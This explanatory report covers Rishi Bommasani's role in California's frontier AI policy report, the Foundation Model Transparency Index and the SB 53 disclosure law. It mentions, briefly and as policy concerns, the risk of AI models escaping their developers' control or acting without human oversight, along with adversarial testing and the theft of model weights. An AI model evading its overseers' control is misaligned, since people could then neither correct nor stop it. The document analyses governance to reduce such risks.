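# Rishi Bommasani, the California Report on Frontier AI Policy and SB 53

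## Bommasani's part in the report and how the report came about

Rishi Bommasani is a computer scientist at Stanford University who studies how AI affects society and the economy, and how to govern it. He was one of two lead writers of the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which sets out principles for governing the most capable AI models. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked for the report in September 2024, the same month he vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047. The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models published the final version on 17 June 2025. On 29 September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which makes AI developers disclose how they manage severe risks. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, California was the first state to enact a statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI.

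Bommasani is one of the report's 23 authors, and legislators wrote SB 53. How much he contributed to the report is a separate question from how much of the law comes from it.

### Career before the report

Bommasani studied mathematics and computer science at Cornell and began his PhD in 2020 at Stanford, where Percy Liang and Dan Jurafsky advised him. In *Fostering Effective Policy for a Brave New AI World*, a 2025 interview published by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), he described moving from building and evaluating AI to the question of how to govern it. He said that cutting-edge models had become too expensive for universities to build, but that academic leadership was still necessary. His HAI profile page, *Rishi Bommasani*, lists him as a Senior Research Scholar and Policy Fellow at the institute.

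Bommasani is the first author of the 2021 paper that coined the term "foundation model". More than 100 scholars from ten Stanford departments worked on the paper. A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks, so one model can be the basis for a chatbot, a coding tool and a translation service. In the interview he said the concept was central to the EU's AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI, although the EU law uses the term "general-purpose AI model".

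The California working group kept Bommasani's term "foundation model". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines frontier models as the most capable foundation models, and its examples from March 2025 include Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1. Under this definition, a model stops being a frontier model as better ones appear. SB 53 instead sets a fixed threshold, defining a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

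Bommasani's other long-running project is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which since 2023 has scored AI developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose. The publication list on his website places him and Kevin Klyman first in the bylines of the 2023 and 2024 editions, and Alexander Wan first in the byline of the 2025 edition.

He also worked on the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which clarifies what the AI Act requires of developers. He has called himself an "independent chair" in that process, but the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) lists him as Vice-Chair of Working Group 1, below two co-chairs. He had signed the first draft with Oliver, Peukert and colleagues in November 2024, also as Vice-Chair.

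### SB 1047, the veto and the governor's request

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have regulated what developers do, as well as what they publish. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the later bill, summarizes SB 1047. Developers would have had to put a safety and security protocol in place before training a frontier model and build in a way to shut the model down. Before release, they would have had to assess the model's risks and add reasonable safeguards, subject to third-party audits. The bill would have prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and created a state agency, the Board of Frontier Models, to oversee these rules. Its threshold was a training cost of $100 million. Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, added that developers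 would have faced a form of liability, and that the "critical harms" the bill addressed included cyberattacks and the creation of weapons of mass destruction.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he pointed out that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies are in California. His main objection, quoted in Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, was that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous and that the public could gain a "false sense of security". He also wanted rules based on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". But in the same message he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he called for safety protocols and enforceable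 consequences. Gluck also reported strong resistance from many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, and the reasons in the message may not fully explain the veto.

Newsom commissioned the report immediately after the veto, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. He turned to Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford HAI; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. By the working group's account, he asked them to help the state find an effective approach to the deployment, use and governance of generative AI, with "suitable guardrails to minimize material risks". The group read this as mainly a question about frontier models. It left out AI's effects on work and the environmental impact of data centers, and it did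 not try to cover every way people can misuse AI.

### Who wrote the report

Li, Cuéllar and Chayes co-led the report, and Bommasani and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment were the lead writers. There were also five senior advisors, including Percy Liang, who had supervised Bommasani's doctorate, and a writing and editing group of thirteen, ten of them at Stanford. According to the credits, that group's contributions varied and included initial drafting, editorial review and analysis of feedback, but the credits do not list who drafted which section. Everyone took part as an individual scholar, not on behalf of an institution.

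On his website, Bommasani describes himself as "the lead author" of a report that "led to the first US laws on frontier AI". Both claims are somewhat generous. Singer has the same credit as he does, and the governor gave the task to the three co-leads, though Bommasani's name comes first and the working group recommends the short citation "Bommasani and Singer et al."

The working group took no position for or against any bill, and it was the legislature that turned its principles into statute. There is good evidence that legislators meant to do so. The Assembly committee's analysis of July 2025 describes SB 53 as a bill that "seeks to implement the recommendations" of the working group, and the committee proposed amendments to bring in more of them. The claim that the report led to more than one law is harder to defend. The report mentions frontier AI bills already under consideration in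 New York and Illinois, so it may have influenced those bills later, but they did not begin with it.

The report's reference list is a better measure of Bommasani's contribution. It includes seven works of which he is the first author, among them the 2021 paper, the 2024 edition of the index and a 2023 piece on how to sort foundation models into regulatory tiers. The working group therefore drew on his research, but the citations don't establish that he wrote the passages that use it. Some of the ideas were also not his alone. The 2025 paper in *Science* on evidence-based AI policy, which underlies much of the report's approach, has Li, Cuéllar, Chayes and Singer among its twenty authors.

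### What the working group counted as evidence

Newsom had asked for an empirical basis, but the most serious harms had not happened yet. The working group took its statement of the problem from the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to which Bommasani also contributed. That report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early, on thin evidence, may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary, while governments that wait for firm evidence may find that capabilities have jumped and that it is too late to protect anyone.

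The working group responded first by widening what counts as evidence beyond observed harm to include historical comparison, modeling, simulation and adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. It argued that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that one would cause extensive harm.

Much of the report covers historical cases. Researchers had identified security weaknesses in computer networks well before 1988, when a graduate student's worm compromised 5 to 10 percent of machines on the internet. By then the weak design was hard to undo. Tobacco companies confirmed the dangers of smoking in their own research but publicly cast doubt on them. ExxonMobil's scientists modeled global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company called such projections speculative. Shorter passages on pesticides, building codes and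 seat belts describe industries that continued to thrive under regulation. The working group said it was not attributing the motives of tobacco or oil companies to AI developers.

The ExxonMobil case is a strong argument for taking projections seriously because the company's projections turned out to be accurate. But AI projections have no comparable record of accuracy, and the working group conceded that a rigorous science of AI evaluation does not exist. The tobacco and oil cases better support the narrower claim that a company may hold evidence about its product that the public needs and cannot get.

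The working group recommended using marginal risk to decide which risks deserve attention. Marginal risk is the risk that a foundation model adds to the risk already posed by earlier technologies. Suppose a chatbot explains how to culture a dangerous bacterium. The marginal risk is small if a search engine turns up the same instructions in a few minutes, but larger if the chatbot also corrects a novice's mistakes at each step, which no search engine does. Bommasani had worked on this idea before, in the debate over whether developers should release models openly for anyone to download. In the Stanford interview, he said this earlier work informed a federal report on open models and shaped the US approach to them.

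The evidence was already clear for some harms, including scams, child sexual abuse material, bias and privacy violations. It was partial for AI-enabled biological attacks, large-scale hacking and loss of human control, and experts who read the same results disagreed on whether such harm was decades or months away. For these harms, the working group turned to evidence-generating policy, meaning rules designed to produce the information that later policy needs. Its main examples were public disclosure by developers, access for outside researchers and a system for reporting harmful incidents. A government can justify such rules before anyone has settled how large the risk is, which offers a way around the evidence dilemma. But the rules require compliance work, may expose trade secrets and do not by themselves stop a dangerous release. The working group treated transparency as a means to accountability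 that was often insufficient on its own.

### The eight principles

The working group condensed its advice into eight principles. Four cover how to make policy. Policymakers should balance the benefits of interventions against material risks, draw on a broad range of evidence, act early because early design choices are hard to reverse, and align incentives so that rules protect consumers, use the industry's expertise and recognize developers that lead in safety practices. The other four cover policy instruments. Greater transparency should serve accountability, competition and public trust, under an approach the group called "trust but verify", which relies on developers' knowledge of their own models but lets others check their claims. Whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information-sharing are the means of increasing transparency. Adverse event reporting, which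 collects reports of harm after release, should show regulators what goes wrong in practice. The thresholds that determine which developers a rule covers should fit the rule's purpose, and the state should be able to change them.

### The draft and the replies to it

Outside reviewers, including Bengio, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Helen Toner of Georgetown University, commented on a draft before the working group released it in March 2025. The group then invited public comment and received more than 60 responses, at least a quarter each from academia, business and civil society. It summarized the responses without names, so readers can see the range of opinion but cannot trace most changes to the people who asked for them.

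Some respondents objected to the historical cases, pointing out that AI companies already publish safety reports and invite outside testers, which makes them more cooperative than tobacco or oil companies were. Others considered third-party evaluation too immature to rely on because it had no agreed standards and evaluators had poor access to the models. Respondents were divided on compute thresholds, which determine whether a rule covers a model by the amount of computation used to train it. Some called the thresholds necessary and others wanted the group to reject them more firmly, but everyone who raised the subject agreed that they have significant flaws. A few doubted that California had the technical staff to oversee AI.

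The group kept its own view on many of these points but revised every main section:

- **Evidence of risk.** New paragraphs reported that evidence on weapons risks and loss of control had grown since March. Anthropic, for example, had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.
- **Transparency.** The final version acknowledges that mandatory disclosure may face challenges under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. It also brings in whistleblower protection for people who are not employees, and it makes clear that the proposed legal safe harbors are for outside researchers and not for AI companies.
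- **Incident reporting.** The group put more weight on starting with a narrow definition of a reportable event, so that trivial reports do not bury serious ones.
- **Thresholds.** It strengthened its criticism of rules that rely on training compute alone.

The group also gave more attention to models that companies use internally before release, and to the relationship between state and federal law.

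### Bommasani's own views on policy

*Advancing Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, published in *Science* in 2025, has a similar outlook to the report. In the interview of 8 September 2025, Bommasani explained the problem behind the paper by comparing public health policy, which usually rests on observation, with economic policy, which also admits theoretical methods such as forecasting. He wanted a standard for AI that balances the two approaches, and incentives that produce credible evidence faster. His proposals included giving good-faith outside testers the kind of legal protection that some companies offer to friendly hackers.

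Bommasani was cautious about what policy had achieved. He said that most AI policy ideas were "highly speculative", that governments had put few of them into practice, and that there was little evidence of whether they worked. He could say that self-driving cars were getting incrementally safer, but he added, "I have no idea if we're making language models safer." He also suggested that changing business incentives might sometimes be better than regulation, because markets can move faster than governments and their incentives can outlast a change of administration. This is compatible with the report, which mentions insurance as one way to make companies bear the cost of the harm they cause. His biography might lead one to expect more enthusiasm for legislation. When he was asked about his most influential work three weeks before Newsom signed SB 53, he talked about the foundation models paper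 and his work for European and federal policymakers, and didn't mention the California report or the bill.

Singer was the lead writer who assessed SB 53 in print. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) presented the law as a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency measures". The phrase echoes the report, but Bommasani did not co-write the commentary, so it is not evidence of his view of the law.

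A year later he helped found a non-profit research organization, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL). Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced it on 10 November 2026 in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which also sets out their shared outlook. They consider advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change. They reject both the belief that superintelligence will overcome such obstacles and the wish to preserve existing institutions as they are. They see making AI models pursue the goals people intend as only one of several defenses, and they consider resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm, the most neglected.

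There is still demand for better evidence. Many forecasts of explosive progress assume that AI will automate AI research, and most tests of that assumption use tasks with easily checked answers. Kapoor and colleagues plan to run regular tests on long, open-ended research tasks instead. In the first test, expert reviewers rejected the AI agents' papers.

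## What the transparency index measured and what the report took from it

The working group wanted developers to disclose more, and much of its evidence of what they weren't disclosing came from the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Bommasani and colleagues called the 2024 edition a "key resource" and used its scores to help decide which kinds of information the state should ask for.

### How the index works

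Researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) produce the index with colleagues at other universities. Each of its 100 indicators is a question about one piece of information, with notes on what counts as an adequate answer and an example. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) divides the current indicators into three domains. The 34 "upstream" indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power; 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities and risks; and 36 "downstream" indicators cover how people use it and what rules apply to them.

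The team first invites each company to answer all 100 questions in writing, usually within four weeks. It calls the resulting documents transparency reports, but they are different from the transparency reports SB 53 requires. If an important company declines, the team compiles the answers from what the company has already published. Two team members then independently score every answer 1 or 0. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4 percent of 1,300 decisions and settled the other 138 by discussion.

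Companies then see their scores and can contest them, correct mistakes or supply more information. In 2025 companies clarified or updated an average of 18.9 answers each at this stage, and the average score rose by almost 10 points. Every indicator counts equally toward the total score, which is out of 100.

The first indicator in the 2025 edition covers how a developer acquires its training data. The notes list six methods, plus a category for anything else: using existing public datasets, crawling the web, reusing data from the developer's own products, licensing data, having people create or annotate it, and generating it with AI models. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI's answer for its o3 model, a sentence from the documentation released with it. The sentence says that OpenAI used "diverse datasets", including publicly available information, information obtained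 through partners, and information from users, human trainers and researchers. The scorers gave this answer 0 because they decided it left the exact methods unclear. It does not distinguish downloading a dataset from crawling the web, and the word "including" means that OpenAI may have used methods it did not mention.

In Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, IBM answered the same question by listing four methods: public datasets, web crawling, licensed data and data generated by models. The scorers found this clear and awarded the point. OpenAI did earn the point for a separate indicator on crawling, because it named its crawler, GPTBot, and explained how website owners can block it.

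Companies earn these points for disclosing information, whatever that information shows. IBM earned one for stating that it has no way of detecting text written by its models. A developer can earn the point for carbon emissions by publishing an estimate and explaining the method, even if no one outside the company has confirmed the figure. Equal weighting is also a drawback, because publishing terms of use counts as much as stating what level of risk would stop a release. A high total shows that a company has disclosed a lot, but it is not a safety rating.

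### Three editions

For the first edition, in October 2023, the team searched for public information on ten companies. Scores ranged from 12 for Amazon to 54 for Meta and averaged 37. According to Wan and colleagues, this edition contributed to the EU AI Act's transparency requirements and a bill in the US Congress.

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), published that May, applied the same 100 indicators to 14 developers. The average score rose to 58 and the top score to 85. For this edition, however, the team asked companies to submit answers instead of relying on what it could find itself. Companies disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Three smaller developers, AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer, earned roughly half their points this way. The team marked which disclosures were new. Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024), for instance,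 lists the size of IBM's training data, 2.5 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process), as already public. Much of the improvement between the two editions therefore happened because the index team asked. That is a success for the index, but it makes the higher scores weaker evidence of what companies would have done unprompted.

The third edition scored 13 companies, with an average of 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest total so far, while xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last place with 14. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) announced the results on 9 December 2025, almost six months after the California report. No 2026 edition had appeared by late July 2026, when Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) was still the current version of the project's website. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026) published the 2025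 paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* without a new round of scoring.

### Why the average fell

The announcement's title suggests that companies became more secretive, and some did. But the fall from 58 to 40.69 greatly overstates the change, because the team had changed both the index's criteria and the list of companies it scored.

Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the team made the other 36 by revising, splitting or merging old ones. It also made the criteria stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for a vague account of its model's capabilities, such as "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model to improve.

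The change in companies accounts for even more of the drop. Four of the 13 companies were new to the index, and all four scored poorly: DeepSeek 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. The nine companies in both editions averaged about 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025. Their average fell by about 6 points, compared with 17 for the full index, and part of that 6-point drop must come from the harder questions.

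The way the team collected answers changed too. All nine returning companies had submitted their own answers in 2024, but Anthropic and Mistral did not in 2025. On average, companies whose answers the team compiled scored about half as high as those that wrote their own, partly because outsiders cannot find unpublished information and perhaps also because secretive companies are less likely to take part.

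The best evidence of a real decline comes from the few questions that did not change. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider, but neither did so in 2025. Meta still named the type of chip it used but no longer said how many. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit answers also fell, from 74 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025. Yet IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16, even though the test was harder. The evidence suggests a modest decline among most of the returning companies, with large differences between them.

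### The five areas where the working group wanted disclosure

The working group relied on the 2024 scores because it finished before any of this was known. It identified five areas where developers disclosed too little and it saw clear reasons for more disclosure. The percentages below are the average share of available points that companies earned. The 2025 results come from different indicators and companies, so they show where disclosure stood later but do not measure change since 2024.

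| Area | What the working group wanted to know | Evidence of a gap in the report | Result in the 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition | Whether developers crawl, license or pay people for data | 32% | 31% |
| Safety practices | The risks, the measures against them and how the two relate | 47% for risks, 31% for mitigations | 32% for risks, 37% for mitigations |
| Security practices | How developers prevent theft of unreleased models | Earlier research on security practices | 8 of 13 companies described measures against theft |
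| Pre-deployment testing | How rigorous and independent the tests are | Arguments about how people interpret test results | 4 of 13 companies tested for risks before release and published results with the model |
| Downstream impact | Where in the economy people use the models | 15% | 29% |

The working group gave several reasons for disclosing where data comes from. An exclusive license can shut out competitors, a dataset may contain child sexual abuse material or harmful examples planted by an attacker, and the data's owners may not have agreed to its use. The group also wanted developers to publish the reasoning behind their safety decisions as well as a list of precautions. Companies that build products on a model could then see which risks the developer had dealt with and which were left to them.

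The 2024 edition had no indicator on preventing theft, so the group drew on other work to argue for security. It focused on a model's weights, the numerical values the model learns in training, because anyone who steals them has the model. An earlier study had catalogued ways to protect weights, including access controls and the detection of insider threats, but outsiders could not tell whether leading developers used several of them. The group also argued that the public may take pre-deployment testing as an assurance of safety, so readers need to know how long outside testers had with the model, how much access they got, who paid them and whether they were free to publish their findings.

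Downstream impact had the lowest score, but developers may not have the missing information. Once a company releases a model's weights, anyone can run the model without telling the company. The working group suggested that services that host models for download, or run them for customers, could periodically publish figures on how much the models are used. This would shift some of the disclosure work away from developers.

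The index could show what information was missing, but the working group had to judge which gaps mattered for policy, so the scores alone did not determine the five areas. Safety practices are included even though companies scored better on risks than on data. The 2023 edition also found companies secretive about computing costs, but that is not one of the five areas.

### Bommasani's two roles

Bommasani is the first author of the index's 2024 edition and a lead writer of the report that relies on it. Percy Liang, one of the working group's senior advisors, also helped write the 2024 edition. Daniel Ho, another senior advisor, sits on the index's advisory board with Arvind Narayanan, who reviewed the draft report.

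This is no reason to reject the scores, because the team publishes its criteria and its reason for each point, and companies can object before publication. Wan and colleagues report in their statement of interests that Bommasani has never been affiliated with any of the companies they scored.

The report cannot independently confirm the index's view of what developers should disclose, because some of the same people worked on both. The index is meant to increase transparency as well as measure it, so its creators already favored more transparency before the governor asked for advice. An outside team might have weighted the indicators or chosen different ones, and the report does not test whether that would have changed its priorities.

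### Why disclosure to the public

In most cases, the working group preferred that developers publish this information rather than give it only to a government agency. Citizens, journalists, academics and civil society groups are often the first to notice harm from a technology, while governments have limited resources to look for it. Some respondents to the draft wanted more of the disclosure to be confidential, and the group accepted this for certain material. Commercially sensitive details could go to the government if it kept them secure, and some information might go only to approved auditors.

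Publication would also help the government check the AI systems it buys, understand current practice well enough to write sensible rules, and direct its limited enforcement staff to the companies that seem to need attention.

### Objections to transparency and the working group's replies

The working group considered whether disclosure would expose trade secrets or harm security or privacy. It saw little commercial harm in publishing what competitors already know, and said companies could give the rest to the government in confidence. It thought general descriptions of risk were safe to publish, but said people should report specific vulnerabilities first to those able to fix them. It saw privacy as rarely at stake, except perhaps where disclosures covered a company's internal training data or detailed records of use.

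Disclosure requirements can be challenged as compelled speech, because the First Amendment can limit the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. The working group noted that courts are more likely to uphold a requirement if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and the burden is not excessive. This favors asking a company for the date of a test over asking for its opinion of its own social effects. Some safety disclosures fall in between, because whether a risk is acceptable is partly a matter of judgment.

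On cost, the working group pointed out that companies already produce much of this information for their own use, and that the state could avoid duplicate requests. The last objection is from critics of "transparency washing", who fear that companies will publish documents instead of changing anything. In response, the group proposed publishing to clear standards, so that outsiders can compare companies, and planning in advance how to act on the results.

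Most of these replies rest on a more general claim, that the industry is "not at the Pareto frontier". At the Pareto frontier, getting more of one good thing means giving up some of another, so a company there would have to sacrifice some security or competitive advantage to become more open. The working group believed that AI companies were still far enough from the frontier to disclose much more with little or no sacrifice.

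Low scores do not establish this, because the index measures how much companies disclose but not what they would lose by disclosing more. A company's position relative to the frontier depends on both. A company with a score of 30 may be withholding 70 harmless facts or 70 valuable ones. Wan and colleagues themselves say that research has yet to answer what the drawbacks of transparency are and when it truly conflicts with other values.

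Comparisons between companies are better evidence. IBM's score of 95 shows that a commercial developer can answer nearly every question and stay in business. But IBM is a weak guide to what OpenAI or Google could disclose without hurting their business. It sells to other businesses, which have reason to want assurances about a model's data and risks, and it says it does not train on customers' prompts. It estimated that training its Granite 3.0 8B model took 5.66 × 10^23 computing operations, less than a hundredth of SB 53's threshold for a frontier model, so its secrets are probably worth less to competitors.

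Anthropic and OpenAI are a closer match, and comparing them supports the working group. In 2025, Anthropic scored 46 and OpenAI scored 35. Anthropic disclosed everything that OpenAI did, with two exceptions, and earned points on 13 indicators where OpenAI earned none. If one of two direct rivals can publish this information, it is hard to argue that publishing it would ruin the other. Similarly, Anthropic and Google both described how they prevent the theft of their models, even though both declined to answer some questions on security grounds.

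The claim is less convincing for the technical details of how a company builds its models. Google argued that figures for computing power and model size might be harmless separately but could reveal its methods when combined with details of the design and training data. In its replies, the working group considered one kind of information at a time and did not fully answer this argument. Anthropic said it withheld information on 27 indicators to protect its competitive position. Outsiders cannot easily check such explanations because the evidence is in the withheld material.

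Copyright owners are suing several developers, and Anthropic settled one case for $1.5 billion, so a company that lists its training data sources may be giving evidence to people with a claim against it. That is a real disadvantage for the company but not clearly one for the public, which has an interest in knowing whether developers obtained their data lawfully. The working group's claim is therefore strongest for risks, safeguards and testing, and it needs more argument for data acquisition, the first of its five areas.

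Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers don't voluntarily disclose more because they want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one. In 2025 they scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, and all five ranked in the middle. A company may withhold information that would cost it almost nothing to publish when the benefits go mostly to the public, which is an argument for requiring disclosure by law.

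## What SB 53 makes developers disclose, compared with the report

When the California Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 on 28 May 2025, the bill protected whistleblowers and called for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups, but it did not yet require AI developers to publish their safety plans. LegiScan's record of the bill, *CA SB53* (2025), shows that the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, amended it on 8 July, three weeks after the working group released its final report. The next day he announced in a press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, that the bill would now require the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents. He said these provisions drew on the group's recommendations.

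The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also credits the report. Its opening findings include the statement that the working group "has recommended sound principles", and several of the findings closely follow the group's eight principles. But the finding on increasing transparency omits third-party evaluations, which the group had included.

The report was one of several sources for SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted it on risk, scope, disclosure, incidents and whistleblowers in a provision-by-provision analysis of the bill on 11 September 2025, but also said that the bill drew on SB 1047 and the EU AI Act. Wiener presented the disclosure duties as turning companies' voluntary commitments into law. The governor's office called the law "responsive to the recommendations" in *Governor Newsom signs SB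 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), while the report's three co-leads said more cautiously that it "moves us towards" their principles.

### What developers must publish and report

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained or started training a frontier model. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million are large frontier developers and have more duties.

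Most of these duties concern catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes information that people can already find in similar form elsewhere, which is close to the working group's idea of marginal risk.

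A large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it. The framework describes how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it manages models that only its own staff use. The law lists ten such subjects but sets no safety standard for any of them. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

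Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller company's report need only cover basic facts such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Companies can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if they describe and justify the redactions.

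Some information goes only to the state. Large frontier developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

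The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, a limit legislators reduced from $10 million. The penalty covers missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and failure to follow the company's own framework. It applies only to large frontier developers, whose revenue is at least 500 times the maximum penalty. Smaller companies must also report incidents, but they do not face this penalty if they fail to.

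| Subject | What the working group wanted | What SB 53 requires | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition | Disclosure of how developers obtain data | Nothing | Absent |
| Safety practices | Disclosure of risks, safeguards and the reasoning that connects them | A framework and risk summaries, for catastrophic risk only | Narrowed |
| Security practices | Disclosure of how developers protect unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders | A description of these protections in the framework | Adopted |
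| Pre-deployment testing | Results, plus the time, access, payment and freedom to publish given to outside testers | Summaries of results and of the extent of outside involvement | Narrowed |
| Downstream impact | Figures on how people use models across the economy | Nothing | Absent |
| Third-party evaluation | Independent assessment of models | A description of how the company uses outside assessors | Narrowed |
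| Protection for outside researchers | A legal safe harbor for good-faith safety testing | Nothing | Absent |
| Incident reporting | Mandatory reports from developers, voluntary ones from users, and criteria that agencies can revise | Both kinds of report, but under a fixed definition | Narrowed |
| Thresholds | Tests that fit the rule's purpose, do not rely on compute alone and can change | Compute and revenue, with yearly advice on updating them | Narrowed |

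The security provision matches the report most closely, since both documents refer to unreleased model weights and to threats from inside and outside the company. SB 53 leaves out two of the report's disclosure areas, data acquisition and downstream impact, which have little to do with catastrophic risk as the law defines it. California already had a law on training data, AB 2013, although Bommasani and colleagues thought more detail on data acquisition was needed. No comparable provision covered downstream impact, where developers had scored worst in the transparency index.

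The law also does little to make disclosures comparable, because each company chooses its own risk thresholds and level of detail. The working group had wanted clear standards, and the committee complained that the documents companies publish with their models vary widely in depth. Wiener's office defended the law's general approach in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a September 2025 press release, by comparing it with the EU's. European companies give their safety plans privately to a government agency, while California's disclosures are less detailed but public.

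### The dropped audits and outside testing

The July version of the bill required independent audits of developers' compliance from 2030, but that requirement was gone by September. The Assembly committee listed the removal first among the changes made to address opponents' concerns and noted that the requirement had matched the working group's emphasis on independent evaluation. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the bill's weakening to technology industry lobbying.

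The working group argued for outside evaluation because developers' knowledge of their models is limited. A company can disclose only the risks it has found, and its staff and contractors may all miss the same ones. Thousands of outside researchers could test a model in more ways, and they have no commercial ties to its developer. Many already have access to the models but are afraid to test them, because companies' terms of service often prohibit this kind of research and allow the company to ban or sue researchers who do it. The group therefore supported a safe harbor like the one that protects people who look for security flaws in software.

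Audits would not have solved that problem. An auditor checks whether a company follows its framework, while an outside researcher may find a danger that the framework does not cover. A company would probably also pay its own auditor, and the working group classed paid contractors as second parties rather than independent third parties. The missing safe harbor is therefore at least as large a departure from the report as the missing audits, though it attracted less attention.

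Without either, the state depends heavily on what companies say about themselves. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith, but it doesn't provide for anyone to check them. That leaves whistleblowers to do much of the verifying that "trust but verify" calls for.

Illinois has since adopted the audit requirement that California dropped. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

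### The dispute over thresholds

Bommasani and colleagues warned against using company size or training compute alone to decide which companies a rule should cover. Generic measures of size, such as headcount, can miss a small developer with a powerful model (their example was the Chinese company DeepSeek) and include a huge company from another industry that is only experimenting with AI. Training compute is easier to defend, since a developer can estimate it in advance. But better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a given capability needs, and training compute does not reflect how widely people use a model. A training threshold also ignores the computation a model uses to answer questions, which companies have begun to increase. The group concluded that compute should serve at most as a first filter, to identify developers that may need closer scrutiny.

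SB 53 first selects companies by the compute they use to train a model, then sorts them by revenue. This removes one of the group's objections, because a supermarket chain with high revenue is not covered unless it trains a frontier model. The other objection still applies. A startup with revenue of $40 million that trains a model above the compute threshold must publish a basic report but doesn't need a framework. A company with revenue of $10 billion whose model uses half the threshold amount has no duties under the law, however dangerous the model is.

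The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet used the report to attack this arrangement. Their joint letter, quoted in the committee's analysis, reproduced the passage on DeepSeek and argued that the bill should focus on a model's risk instead of its developer's size. They had a fair point about the revenue test, but they overstated it by saying that the bill covered frontier models only if their developers had at least $500 million in revenue. Smaller frontier developers had duties too. The working group had also accepted small-business exemptions meant to encourage startups, and one of SB 53's stated aims is to avoid burdening smaller companies "behind the frontier", but that does not justify a lighter regime for a small company at the frontier.

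The groups also cited the report, less convincingly, to argue against sending quarterly risk summaries to the state. They pointed to its advice to be careful with details of specific vulnerabilities, but that advice was about publication, and the report accepted confidential disclosure to the government.

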